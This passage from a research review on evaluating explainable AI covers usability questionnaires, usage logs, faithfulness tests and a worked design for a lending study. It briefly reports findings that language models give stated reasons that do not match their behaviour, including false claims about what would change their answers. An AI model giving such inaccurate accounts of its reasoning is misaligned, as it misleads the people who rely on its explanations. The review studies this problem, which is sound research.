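Decision time is easier to collect because software can record it without interrupting anyone. But a long decision may mean that someone was reading carefully, was confused or had taken a break. In the house-price experiment, people without explanations took an average of about 24 minutes and the other groups took about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. This could be because the explanations took little effort to read or because many people did not read them closely, and total time is not enough to distinguish between the two.

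Eye-tracking can show whether people looked at an explanation and for how long. Pupils also tend to widen during harder mental work, but they react to screen brightness too. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Some of its rhythms change with mental workload, but blinks and movement disturb the signal. Neither method shows whether people understood what they read. Mangold and colleagues found that only a few studies used such measures. They suggest recording clicks as a cheaper alternative because eye-tracking and EEG need special equipment.

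High mental effort can be a good or bad sign, whichever measure researchers use. It is a bad sign if people struggle through an explanation and make no better decisions, but it can also mean that they are checking the AI's advice. That may have happened when Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds and over-reliance fell. Low effort is just as ambiguous, because people may have understood the explanation easily or ignored it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding, skipped them and accepted the AI's recommendation.

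Researchers can compare people's effort on cases where the AI is right with their effort on cases where it is wrong. This shows whether an explanation directs effort to the cases that need it, which average time alone can't show. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, and two explanations each add an average of 20 seconds to a decision. The first adds 20 seconds to every case, and people catch no more errors than before. The second adds 10 seconds when the AI is right and 60 when it is wrong, and people catch more errors.

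### What people learn

Some explanations are meant to teach people something they can use later without the AI. Performance while people use the AI cannot measure this learning, since they may just be following good advice. Researchers need to test participants without the AI both before and after they practise with it.

For example, suppose two groups start at 60% accuracy without AI. Both reach 80% while practising with the AI, but only one group sees explanations. When the AI is removed, that group scores 68% and the other scores 61%. The explanations account for 7 percentage points of that group's improvement, a benefit the practice scores did not show. A third group that practised without AI would show whether using the AI had helped or hindered learning. If that group reached 70%, people would have learned slightly less from practising with the AI and its explanations than from practising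 without AI. Another test some weeks later would show whether the skill lasted.

Recent results vary with the kind of help people get. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted AI help, and a 2025 study by Kestin and colleagues in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. They also cite a 2026 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which decision support designed to improve both accuracy and learning improved accuracy more consistently. Unrestricted help and a structured tutor differ in many ways besides their explanations, so comparing the first two studies does not show what explanations contribute.

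The house-price experiment gives more direct evidence. In its second part, participants estimated each price before they saw the AI's prediction for that house. Those who had seen explanations did no better than those who had seen only predictions, so the explanations had not measurably improved their own judgement. The AI's help was only partly withdrawn, because its prediction and any explanation still appeared after each estimate. The second part also came straight after the first, so it did not test what participants would remember later.

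## Measuring usability and willingness to use the system

An explanation that improves decisions in an experiment does little good if people find the system too slow or awkward to use at work. Researchers therefore also measure usability, which the international standard ISO 9241-11 divides into three parts. Effectiveness is whether people complete their task and get it right, efficiency is how much time and effort they spend on it, and satisfaction is how they feel about using the system.

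An explanation can improve or worsen a user's decisions, speed and satisfaction. For example, it might lead a loan officer to better or worse decisions, and it might save her time or slow her down by giving her more to read. She might like knowing the AI's reasons, or resent having to click past them 50 times a day.

Researchers can measure effectiveness and efficiency directly, but they often ask people about them instead. One study reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* asked whether the AI had "accelerated or slowed the workflow". Other studies timed participants, and another counted the fewest steps, such as links to click, that each explanation tool needed to provide the right answer.

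### The System Usability Scale

The best-known usability questionnaire is John Brooke's System Usability Scale (SUS). People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive, and each is scored as the answer minus 1. The even-numbered ones are negative, and each is scored as 5 minus the answer. The researcher adds up these scores and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a final score from 0 to 100.

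The table scores one invented user of a loan system, with and without explanations. It shortens the statements and gives the points in brackets.

| Statement | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 (3) | 4 (1) |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 (3) | 3 (2) |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 (4) | 2 (3) |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |
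| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 (3) | 2 (3) |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 (3) | 3 (2) |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 (3) | 3 (2) |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 (2) | 4 (3) |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Total points | 30 | 24 |
| SUS score | 75 | 60 |

A user's score on the System Usability Scale (SUS) can fall by 15 points even if the user feels more confident with explanations. *ProtoTS* (2025), which used the SUS to compare explanations of forecasts, warns that scores for single items mean little on their own. Researchers interested in confidence should therefore measure it separately.

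Researchers can interpret scores, which are not percentages, using a grading scale by Sauro and Lewis. *Avenir-UX* (2026) describes the scale as based on 446 studies and more than 5,000 responses. On this scale, a score of 68 is about average, 75 is a B and 60 is a D.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, found a fall in usability much like the one in the example. They asked 48 people in the US to grant or deny parole while working alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The average SUS score was 75.8 alone, 72.8 with the recommendation and 65.2 with the chart. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, despite the differences in SUS score.

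Boredom may have caused some of the fall in SUS scores. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and filled in the SUS after each set.

The unequal numbers are a bigger problem for the paper's main finding, that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates shrank from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then to 11.1. But gaps due to chance also shrink when people make more decisions. Someone with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but these figures suggest that the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement. The paper presents a trade-off between fairness and usability, but only the loss of usability is reasonably clear.

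The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures the usability of the whole system, not just the explanation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used it to evaluate the complete tool and measured participants' satisfaction with the explanations in a separate questionnaire.

### User experience and technology acceptance

In the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), people rate a system on 26 scales, each running between two opposite words. Their ratings produce six scores: attractiveness, clarity, efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. For example, "not understandable/understandable" belongs to clarity, and "obstructive/supportive" to dependability. Attractiveness measures people's overall impression, and the other five scores help explain it. This makes the UEQ better than the SUS at showing what people disliked. Neither questionnaire predicts whether people will make good decisions.

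The Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis introduced in the 1980s, tries to predict whether people will use a system at all. It has three main measures:

- Perceived usefulness ("Using the system improves my performance in my job") predicts whether people intend to use the system.
- Perceived ease of use ("I find the system easy to use") also predicts intention, partly because people find an easier system more useful.
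- Intention to use ("If I had access to the system, I would use it") predicts actual use.

An explanation can have opposite effects on usefulness and ease of use. If explanations help a loan officer justify refusals but clutter her screen, she may rate the system as more useful but harder to use, and her intention to use it may not change.

Tested questions on usefulness have existed for decades, but researchers had validated only five of the 16 usefulness questionnaires in the papers that Mangold and colleagues reviewed.

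### How well intentions predict use

Only 13 of those 65 papers (20%) measured intention to use. Mangold and colleagues consider this a serious shortcoming in applied research, where developers may later release the system. They recommend asking about intention in every applied study, since people can like a system but never use it because it does not fit their goals. They are less concerned when the measure is missing from controlled experiments that only test cause and effect.

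Their argument relies on the acceptance model's claim that intention directly predicts use, which their review does not test. Other research partly supports the claim. In *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, Turner and colleagues (2010) reviewed 73 articles and found that intention was more likely than usefulness or ease of use to correlate with actual use. This favours asking about intention over relying on usefulness or ease of use.

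A correlation between intention and use doesn't show how much use would rise if an explanation strengthened people's intention to use a system. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Most of these experiments did not involve software, but they give a reason to expect that an explanation will raise use by less than it raises stated intention.

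The gap between intended and actual use could be wider for XAI prototypes. Participants often state their intention after an hour with a system they will never see again, and at work an employer may decide which system they use. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI more than they thought they should, so intentions can also underestimate use.

The advice still seems sound, because the question takes seconds and a clear "no" is worth knowing before release. A "yes" is weaker evidence and does not show that people would use the system well.

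### Professional sleep scorers and a case of misplaced trust

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, October 2025) shows how ratings, speed and accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, marked arousals in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep, and doctors use the number per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

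Each scorer worked on recordings from four patients, each with about three hours of sleep. For two recordings, the AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start. For the other two, scorers worked alone and then used the suggestions to check their work. One recording in each pair came with explanations, including the AI's confidence at each moment and charts of the signals behind each suggestion.

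The table reports accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked arousals that were real with the share of real arousals that the scorer marked. An arousal counts as real if it appears in the hospital's routine scoring, which the researchers had also used to train the AI.

| Condition | Median time | Scorers with AI (F1) | AI alone (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the start, no explanations | 18 min | 0.58 | 0.74 |
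| AI from the start, explanations | 36 min | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| AI as a check, no explanations | 38 min | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| AI as a check, explanations | 66 min | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's and concluded that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI served as a check. About half of that improvement comes from the AI's lower F1 on the recording shown with explanations, which raises the ratio. The scorers' own F1 was 0.07 higher with explanations in the checking conditions and 0.04 lower when they had the AI from the start. Every scorer saw the same recording in a given condition, so an easier or harder patient could have produced either difference.

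The AI improved the scorers' results against one reference standard but not the other. In the two checking conditions, their average F1 against the hospital's scoring rose from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI. Against a consensus that the researchers built mostly from the scorers' own unaided work, the average was 0.57 both before and after the check, because scorers found more real arousals but also added more false ones. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance, so neither standard is clearly correct.

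The ratings favored explanations much more clearly. On ten-point scales, scorers rated the AI with explanations 9.0 for usefulness, 8.8 for trust and 9.0 for enjoyment, compared with 7.4, 7.3 and 7.0 without them. They trusted it slightly more than their own manual scoring (average confidence 8.4). Two scorers would have adopted the system as it was, five wanted minor changes and one wanted major ones. This willingness may not be typical of the profession, since many experts had refused to take part, mainly for fear that AI would replace them or that their expertise would become public.

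Kraft and colleagues inferred that one scorer's trust in the AI was misplaced because the scorer praised it highly, relied on it heavily and scored inaccurately. This scorer said the AI had marked arousals "95% correctly" and accepted most of its suggestions during the checks. Measured against the consensus, the scorer's missed arousals fell from 20 to 1, but false ones rose from 156 to 236, and the F1 stayed at 0.39, the lowest in the group. When the AI was available from the start without explanations, the same scorer looked only at the stretches it had highlighted and finished in five minutes. The scorer's praise and speed alone would have made the AI look successful.

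The scorer's verdict is plausible but not certain. If the scorer meant that the AI found 95% of arousals, that was nearly right, since it found 96% of those in the consensus. However, only 35% of the arousals it marked were in the consensus. The five-minute session also produced the best arousal count of any scorer in that condition. Skipping every unmarked stretch works as long as the AI misses few arousals, but a scorer who does this cannot notice when the AI starts to miss more.

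Scorers came closest to the hospital's arousal counts when they used the AI with explanations as a check. Their counts were about 14% too low, compared with 43% too low when they had the AI from the start without explanations. But the check took more than three times as long, and six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. If a clinic let its staff choose, they might avoid the more careful procedure. The extra time might shrink with practice, because the study required scorers to engage with the explanations and some sped up once they were familiar with them.

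People's impressions of speed were also unreliable. One scorer said work went "much faster" with explanations. That was true when the scorer had the AI from the start, but the check took about twice as long with explanations as without.

### Usage logs

Kraft and colleagues learned of the five-minute shortcut by watching the scorer work. Researchers can detect similar behaviour in a much larger group with usage logs, the automatic records of what people do in a system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists the usual measures, including whether people open an explanation, how many types they open and how long they spend on them. If people rate explanations as very useful but open them in only one case in 20, they are probably rating the idea of having explanations more than their use of them.

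Logs do not record why people behave as they do. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that shows how a patient's risk changes over time and which factors drive it. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior ones. The researchers concluded from interviews that seniors were challenging the AI's logic, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis. One could as easily conclude from the clicks alone that the seniors were confused or that the juniors had stopped checking. Clinicians also felt more confident with the system, although their accuracy was about the same as without it.

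Time is particularly hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people spent a median of 21.4 seconds on a page without written explanations and 22.7 seconds with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second sample of 63 people, explanations raised the median time by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario. The timer kept running while participants entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab. The researchers had therefore decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort. Logging when an explanation is open and whether its tab is active would avoid part of this problem.

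Measuring how often people use a system does not show how they use its predictions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians using an AI that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians consistently looked at its predictions but did not demand detailed explanations, which surprised one of the developers. When the AI put one infant's risk at 76%, they considered the figure and concluded that the risk was low. A usage log would have recorded this the same way as accepting the prediction without thinking.

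## Measuring interpretability and the explanation itself

Usability scores and usage logs cover the whole system, so they cannot show whether people could see how its model reached a decision. Researchers call this interpretability, but they use the word in two ways. It can mean a property of the model, namely how easily a person could work out its decisions by inspecting it. It can also mean a user's sense that the link between the inputs and the output is clear, which is better called perceived transparency.

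Mangold and colleagues start with definitions from earlier work, in which interpretability is how clear a model is to people "in a passive way" and transparency is how much a system reveals about its inner workings. After reviewing 65 studies, they instead define transparency by what the user perceives, as the "perceived clarity of the relationship between feature values and the model's decision". They also argue that interpretability is not passive, because it often depends on an explanation that the system has to provide.

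There is a good reason for the change, since hardly anyone could follow a decision tree with 2,000 branches even though it is open to inspection. But the new definition doesn't cover whether the link people perceive is the real one. A bank could raise perceived transparency by rewriting its refusal letters, even if the new letters revealed no more about the model.

### Rating transparency, usefulness and satisfaction

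Seven of the 65 papers measured perceived transparency, all with unvalidated questionnaires. Mangold and colleagues recommend a set of validated scales by Hellmann and colleagues, which include the item "I understood which item characteristics were considered to generate recommendations". These scales were written for recommender systems, so researchers would need to reword and retest them for a loan model. The item also covers only which characteristics the system considered. An applicant could know that the bank looked at her age, income and balance without knowing which of them led to the refusal.

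Only 26 of the 65 papers included questions about the explanation itself, and seven of those measured both its usefulness and people's satisfaction with it. Just one of the 17 usefulness questionnaires and one of the 15 satisfaction questionnaires were validated.

A question about whether an explanation is useful should specify a purpose, because an explanation can help people understand a system without helping them decide when to trust it. Even then, the answers may reflect the AI's accuracy. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people rated explanations as better and more helpful when they supported a correct answer. Perceived helpfulness was also negatively related to people's performance.

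The best-known questionnaire on satisfaction is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists shortened forms of the eight statements in the version that *Explaining AI Without Code* used.

| Statement | What it asks about |
|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | Perceived understanding |
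| The explanations are satisfactory | Satisfaction |
| They are detailed enough | Amount of information |
| They seem complete | Amount of information |
| They tell me how to use the model | Instructions |
| They are useful for my goals | Usefulness |
| They show me how accurate the model is | Accuracy |
| They let me judge when to trust it | Perceived calibration of trust |

Only one of the eight statements is directly about satisfaction, and some are about information that many explanations do not contain. Suppose someone rates a heat map 4 on six statements and 1 on the two about use and accuracy, for an average of 3.25. If the researchers then add a line saying that the model is 90% accurate, and the accuracy rating rises to 4, the average becomes 3.63, although the heat map has not changed. Researchers should therefore report the ratings for each statement separately.

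Sources disagree about whether this scale is validated. Mangold and colleagues call it the only validated measure of satisfaction with explanations that they know of. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues write that it is widely used but not psychometrically validated. The disagreement seems to be about how much testing is enough. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues report that they had experts judge the candidate questions and that people answered the questions consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency and is usually between 0 and 1. A German translation in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reached 0.75.

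Hoffman and colleagues also asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of, for instance, how cruise control works, and concluded that the scale could distinguish the two. The test was small and the contrast obvious, so it does not show that the scale can detect the difference between two competing heat maps. Consistent answers also do not prove that the items measure satisfaction.

A review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions, which *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes as a tool for independent XAI experts. But an expert who reads only the explanation still cannot tell whether it accurately describes the model.

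### Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without participants, by changing the inputs or the model and observing what happens. In a made-up example, a bank's loan model gives every applicant 15.2 points, adds 0.4 for each $1,000 of income and 2 for each $1,000 in the bank, and subtracts 0.1 for each year of age. The bank approves applicants who score at least 50. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 scores 40, so the bank refuses the loan.

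The bank has two possible explanations:

- A sentence: "Your income is too low for this loan." A language model wrote it after seeing only the application form and the decision.
- A chart that compares the applicant with an average one. The balance takes off 12 points, the income takes off 2 and the age adds 1.

Most applicants would probably find the sentence clearer. It is short and gives a familiar reason, while the chart has three bars, one of which points the other way.

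In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If a loan model needs a number for every feature, for example, they replace the applicant's value for each removed feature with the average.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $55,000 | 42 |
| Account balance | $4,000 | $10,000 | 52 |
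| Age | 32 | 42 | 39 |

The refusal becomes an approval only when the applicant is given the average balance. The chart passes because it ranks the balance first. The sentence fails because an average income would still leave the applicant eight points short of approval.

The result depends on the replacement value. If the researchers used zero instead of the average, removing the income would lower the score by 20 points and removing the balance would lower it by 8, so the sentence would pass. Using the average is closer to what someone wants to know after a refusal, because it shows why this applicant did worse than others, whereas using zero shows where the applicant's points came from. Baer and colleagues list this sensitivity as a known problem of such tests and add that different versions can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

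**Randomising the model.** Researchers can also replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on what the model learned. In the loan example, the chart would change, but the sentence could stay the same if the randomised model still refused the loan, because whoever wrote it never saw the model.

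Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, recommend several random runs because two explanations can be similar by chance. They also warn that passing the test does not prove an explanation correct, because an explanation can change when the model changes and still describe the model wrongly.

**Checking a stand-in model.** Some explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the original. Researchers test this stand-in by counting how often its output matches the original's. Suppose the stand-in for the loan model is the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than $52,000", and it matches the original's decision for 88 of 100 applicants. It can match this often because people with low incomes often have little in the bank. The rule also gives the right decision for the 32-year-old, but for the wrong reason.

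A high match therefore shows that the stand-in predicts the model's decisions, but it may not use the same reasons. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) says stand-ins are likely to be less faithful than explanations that use a model's own parameters, such as the points in the loan model.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. For each property, the table lists a question about the bank's explanation.

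| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Would an identical application get the same explanation? |
| Continuity | Would a balance of $4,010 lead to nearly the same explanation? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the bank refused instead of approving? |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use features that people can understand? |
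| Compactness | Is it short? |
| Composition | Are its format and structure clear? |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain the decision or the explanation is, and is that figure accurate? |
| Context | Does it suit the applicant's needs and knowledge? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know or believe about loans? |
| Controllability | Can the applicant question or correct it? |

Nauta and colleagues place deletion and randomisation tests under correctness, which is also called faithfulness. They place the stand-in check under completeness because it measures how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs.

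The income sentence does well on compactness and coherence but badly on correctness. Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing coherence with correctness. They cite image research in which some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using the AI model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a heat map may conclude that the AI based its output on the bird, even though the map would have looked much the same for any model.

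Between 2014 and 2020, researchers tested coherence more often than correctness. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 conference papers that introduced an XAI method. A third offered only examples that looked convincing, and 58% included a quantitative test. Most papers with such a test covered only one or two of the twelve properties, most often coherence and how well the explanation matched the model's outputs. The income explanation could have scored well on both properties.

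### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation of its own answer is harder to test, because it may give a general principle instead of naming a feature that researchers can remove. Researchers can still check whether the model's answers in similar cases fit its stated reason. In the driving dilemma described earlier, GPT-5.2's explanation cited a principle against active measures, but its answer no longer fit that principle when the researchers swapped the men and the women, so the principle cannot have been its full reason.

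The prediction tests described earlier gave mixed results. Mayne and colleagues found that models' stated reasons contained some information about the models, while *Would this change your answer?* found that trained models often made false claims about what would change their answers.

Both studies compared the stated reasons with the model's behaviour, not with the calculations that produced its answers. Such tests can show that a reason is false or incomplete but cannot prove that it is the real one. For example, the income rule also predicts most of the bank's decisions.

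This matters for studies in which people read or rate such text. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* predicted that written explanations would improve reliance by letting people assess the logic behind the advice instead of comparing the advice with their own intuition. That can work only if the text describes the logic that led to the advice. Otherwise, participants are judging an argument for the AI's answer, and a high rating shows only that the argument was clear or persuasive.

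Before showing participants a written explanation, researchers can change the factor it names and run the model again. If the explanation cites low income, they can raise the income and see whether the model's answer changes. They should also change factors the explanation does not mention, because the answer may stay the same when several factors each support it.

### Whether ratings reveal an unfaithful explanation

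Baer and colleagues tested how people respond as explanations become less faithful. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One stretch of each curve contained a peak or a valley, which decided the class, but the rest of the curve had similar bumps. A heat map highlighted the stretch the AI had supposedly used. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly.

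Participants predicted 69.0% correctly with fully correct heat maps, 62.5% with heat maps at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55% overlap. The difference between the two best groups could be due to chance. Accuracy clearly fell when overlap dropped to 70%, but changed little when it dropped further to 55%. A small gain on a faithfulness test may therefore make no difference to users, particularly if the explanation remains poor.

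Ratings fell too, but more gradually. With fully correct heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group did barely better than guessing. Ratings were related to prediction accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but mostly unrelated in the other groups. This part of the analysis was exploratory. If the pattern holds up, ratings are least informative about people's understanding when the explanation is wrong.

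The study also shows why a faithful explanation may not be enough for people to predict a model's decisions. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heat maps, 28 predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. The heat map showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Every group saw a heat map, so the study cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them.

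### Right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation

AI advice can be right while its explanation is wrong, and the reverse. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations. They asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each person saw three photographs for each combination. Some participants got written explanations, and others got three similar pictures, as in these examples:

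| | Explanation fits the advice | Explanation does not fit the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | The AI names a Magnolia Warbler and shows three Magnolia Warblers | The AI names a Nashville Warbler but shows three other species |
| **Wrong advice** | The AI names the wrong species and shows three birds of that species | The AI names an Orange-crowned Warbler but shows three Tennessee Warblers, the correct species |

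Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. Explanations that were correct in this sense could still do harm, because three matching pictures made a wrong answer look certain. When the AI's advice was wrong, bird experts who saw pictures kept 57% of their right answers if the pictures did not fit the advice, but only 29% if they did.

When the advice was right, matching pictures raised the share of mistakes that non-experts corrected by 26 percentage points. The share rose by 16 points for experts, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The same comparisons showed no significant differences for written explanations.

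Averaging over right and wrong advice would partly hide these opposite effects. One of the paper's own measures also hides them, because it combines the changes in RAIR and RSR into a single distance. For experts who saw pictures, this distance is √(0.16² + 0.28²), or 0.32. Squaring removes the signs, so the distance does not show that matching pictures helped experts when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

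An explanation can also fit the advice without being faithful to how the AI reached it. Morrison and colleagues chose the pictures by comparing features an image model had extracted from the photographs. If the AI used similar features to name the bird, a mixture of species could accurately reflect that it had not clearly told them apart, so an explanation they counted as incorrect might have been faithful.

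People can also dislike a faithful explanation because it exposes a bad model. If a skin-cancer AI relies on the ruler next to a mole, an accurate heat map will highlight the ruler, and a dermatologist will probably rate the heat map poorly. Developers cannot tell from the low rating alone whether the AI or the heat map is at fault. They need to fix the AI if the heat map passes a faithfulness test, but should fix the heat map first if it fails.

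High ratings also need to be checked against the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches the doctor's own view of the case, even though the AI's model does not. The doctor would have good reason to rate that explanation highly, and only testing it against the model could reveal the mismatch.

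## Combining the measures in one study

Researchers can't collect all of these measures in one study, and collecting some measures affects the results of others. They therefore have to decide which measures to include, what order to collect them in, and which result will count most.

### From users to measures

Mangold and colleagues give five guidelines for evaluating XAI systems:

1. Use validated questionnaires, and give all participants the same instructions and questions.
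2. Describe the method fully.
3. Look at several kinds of outcome, since trust alone gives an incomplete picture.
4. Evaluate the explanation as well as the system.
5. In applied studies, ask whether people intend to use the system.

In the third guideline, Mangold and colleagues recommend that researchers consider each kind of outcome but choose only measures that answer their research questions. They suggest six steps: identify the users, choose design goals for them, build the system to serve those goals, turn the goals into research questions, choose measures that answer the questions, and use the results to check whether the system met the goals. The table applies these steps to a bank that wants to give its loan officers an AI with explanations.

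| Design goal | Research question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Do officers get more cases right with the explanation than with the advice alone? | Accuracy of final decisions |
| Responsible use | Do they reject wrong advice, and do they know where the AI tends to fail? | Relative self-reliance (RSR), test of understanding |
| Acceptance | Do they trust the AI and intend to use it? | Trust scale, intention to use |
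| Usability | Is it quick and easy to work with? | System Usability Scale, mental demand, decision time |

Researchers who follow the steps literally might leave out the first row. Mangold and colleagues list responsible use, acceptance and usability as goals for "AI novices", and collaboration and performance as goals for "data experts", who use machine learning for analysis or decisions. A loan officer fits both descriptions because she knows little about machine learning but uses it to make decisions. If researchers classed her as a novice, they might not check whether her decisions improved. Mangold and colleagues intend the categories only as a guide, so the table takes goals from both lists.

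*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* gives more help with shortening the list. The reviewers sorted what 82 user studies had measured into more than 30 properties, including these:

| Group | Property | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Difficulty of the case | 11 |
| Explanation | Whether it is true of the model | 1 |
| Perception | Mental effort | 20 |
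| Perception | Whether the explanation contains what people expected | 25 |
| User experience | Understanding | 33 |
| User experience | Trust | About 30 |
| User experience | Satisfaction | 11 |
| Interaction | Task performance | 23 |
| Interaction | Speed | 12 |

Only one study checked whether its explanations accurately described the model, although some researchers may have checked this separately before involving users. Of the 33 studies that measured understanding, 17 relied entirely on self-reports. The reviewers counted only two studies of reliance, largely because they define reliance as willingness to hand control to the AI. They put changes of decision after advice under "explanation power", which 15 studies measured.

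The reviewers advise researchers to start with the field, the users, the task and the data, then consider the AI model and its purpose, and then the explanation. Each stage narrows the choices at the next. If nobody knows how accurate a lending model is, for example, researchers should find out before they study how officers use its advice. They can then choose measures in five steps:

1. List the properties that matter for this system.
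2. Look for an existing way to measure each one.
3. Set aside those that need no feedback from users, such as faithfulness.
4. Rank the rest, and keep as many as users have time for.
5. Check that the remaining measures still answer the research question, and add interviews if they don't.

### A worked design for the lending AI

Suppose the bank's model is right about 90% of applications, and researchers want to know whether a chart of feature contributions helps officers use the model's advice. They randomly assign each officer to receive the advice with the chart, the advice alone, or no AI. The cases are past loans, because the bank can't know whether people it refused would have repaid.

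Before recruiting anyone, the researchers run a deletion test on the charts they plan to show, and fix any problems it reveals.

| Step | What officers do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer short questions about their experience and general trust in AI | Differences between officers before the study |
| 2 | Decide 12 applications without AI | Starting skill |
| 3 | Decide 30 applications in three blocks of ten, each before and after seeing the advice | Accuracy, RAIR, RSR, decision time |
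| 4 | Rate mental demand after each block | Mental effort |
| 5 | Fill in a trust scale, the System Usability Scale and a question about intention to use | Trust, usability, acceptance |
| 6 | Predict the AI's decisions on ten new applications and say which applicants it tends to misjudge | Understanding |
| 7 | Decide 12 new applications without AI three weeks later | Skill without the AI |

The group without AI decides each application once and skips the questions about the AI. Hoffman and colleagues' eight-item trust scale is short enough for this study, though Jian and colleagues' 12-item scale would also give a distrust score. The follow-up in step 7 measures whether people lose skills by relying on AI, which Raees and Papangelis point out that studies rarely do.

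The measure of general trust comes first because working with the AI could change it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used the same order, measuring people's general tendency to trust before the tasks and their trust in the AI after each set of tasks.

The test of understanding comes after all the decisions and ratings made with the AI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) warns that an experiment's procedure can make people explain the system to themselves. An officer might also trust the AI less after finding it hard to predict. The researchers shouldn't reveal the correct answers until after the follow-up, because feedback would teach officers about both lending and the AI.

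*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites four requirements from Miller for trust ratings: researchers should measure performance, give participants something to lose, let them choose whether to rely on the AI, and vary how trustworthy the AI is. The lending study meets the first three if officers earn a bonus for correct decisions. Meeting the fourth would require a second, less accurate AI and more participants.

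### How many AI errors each person should see

In this design, each officer should see about ten errors, because RSR uses only the errors on which her first answer was right. If her first answer is right on 70% of the errors, ten errors give seven usable cases on average, while three give about two. With two usable cases, her score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

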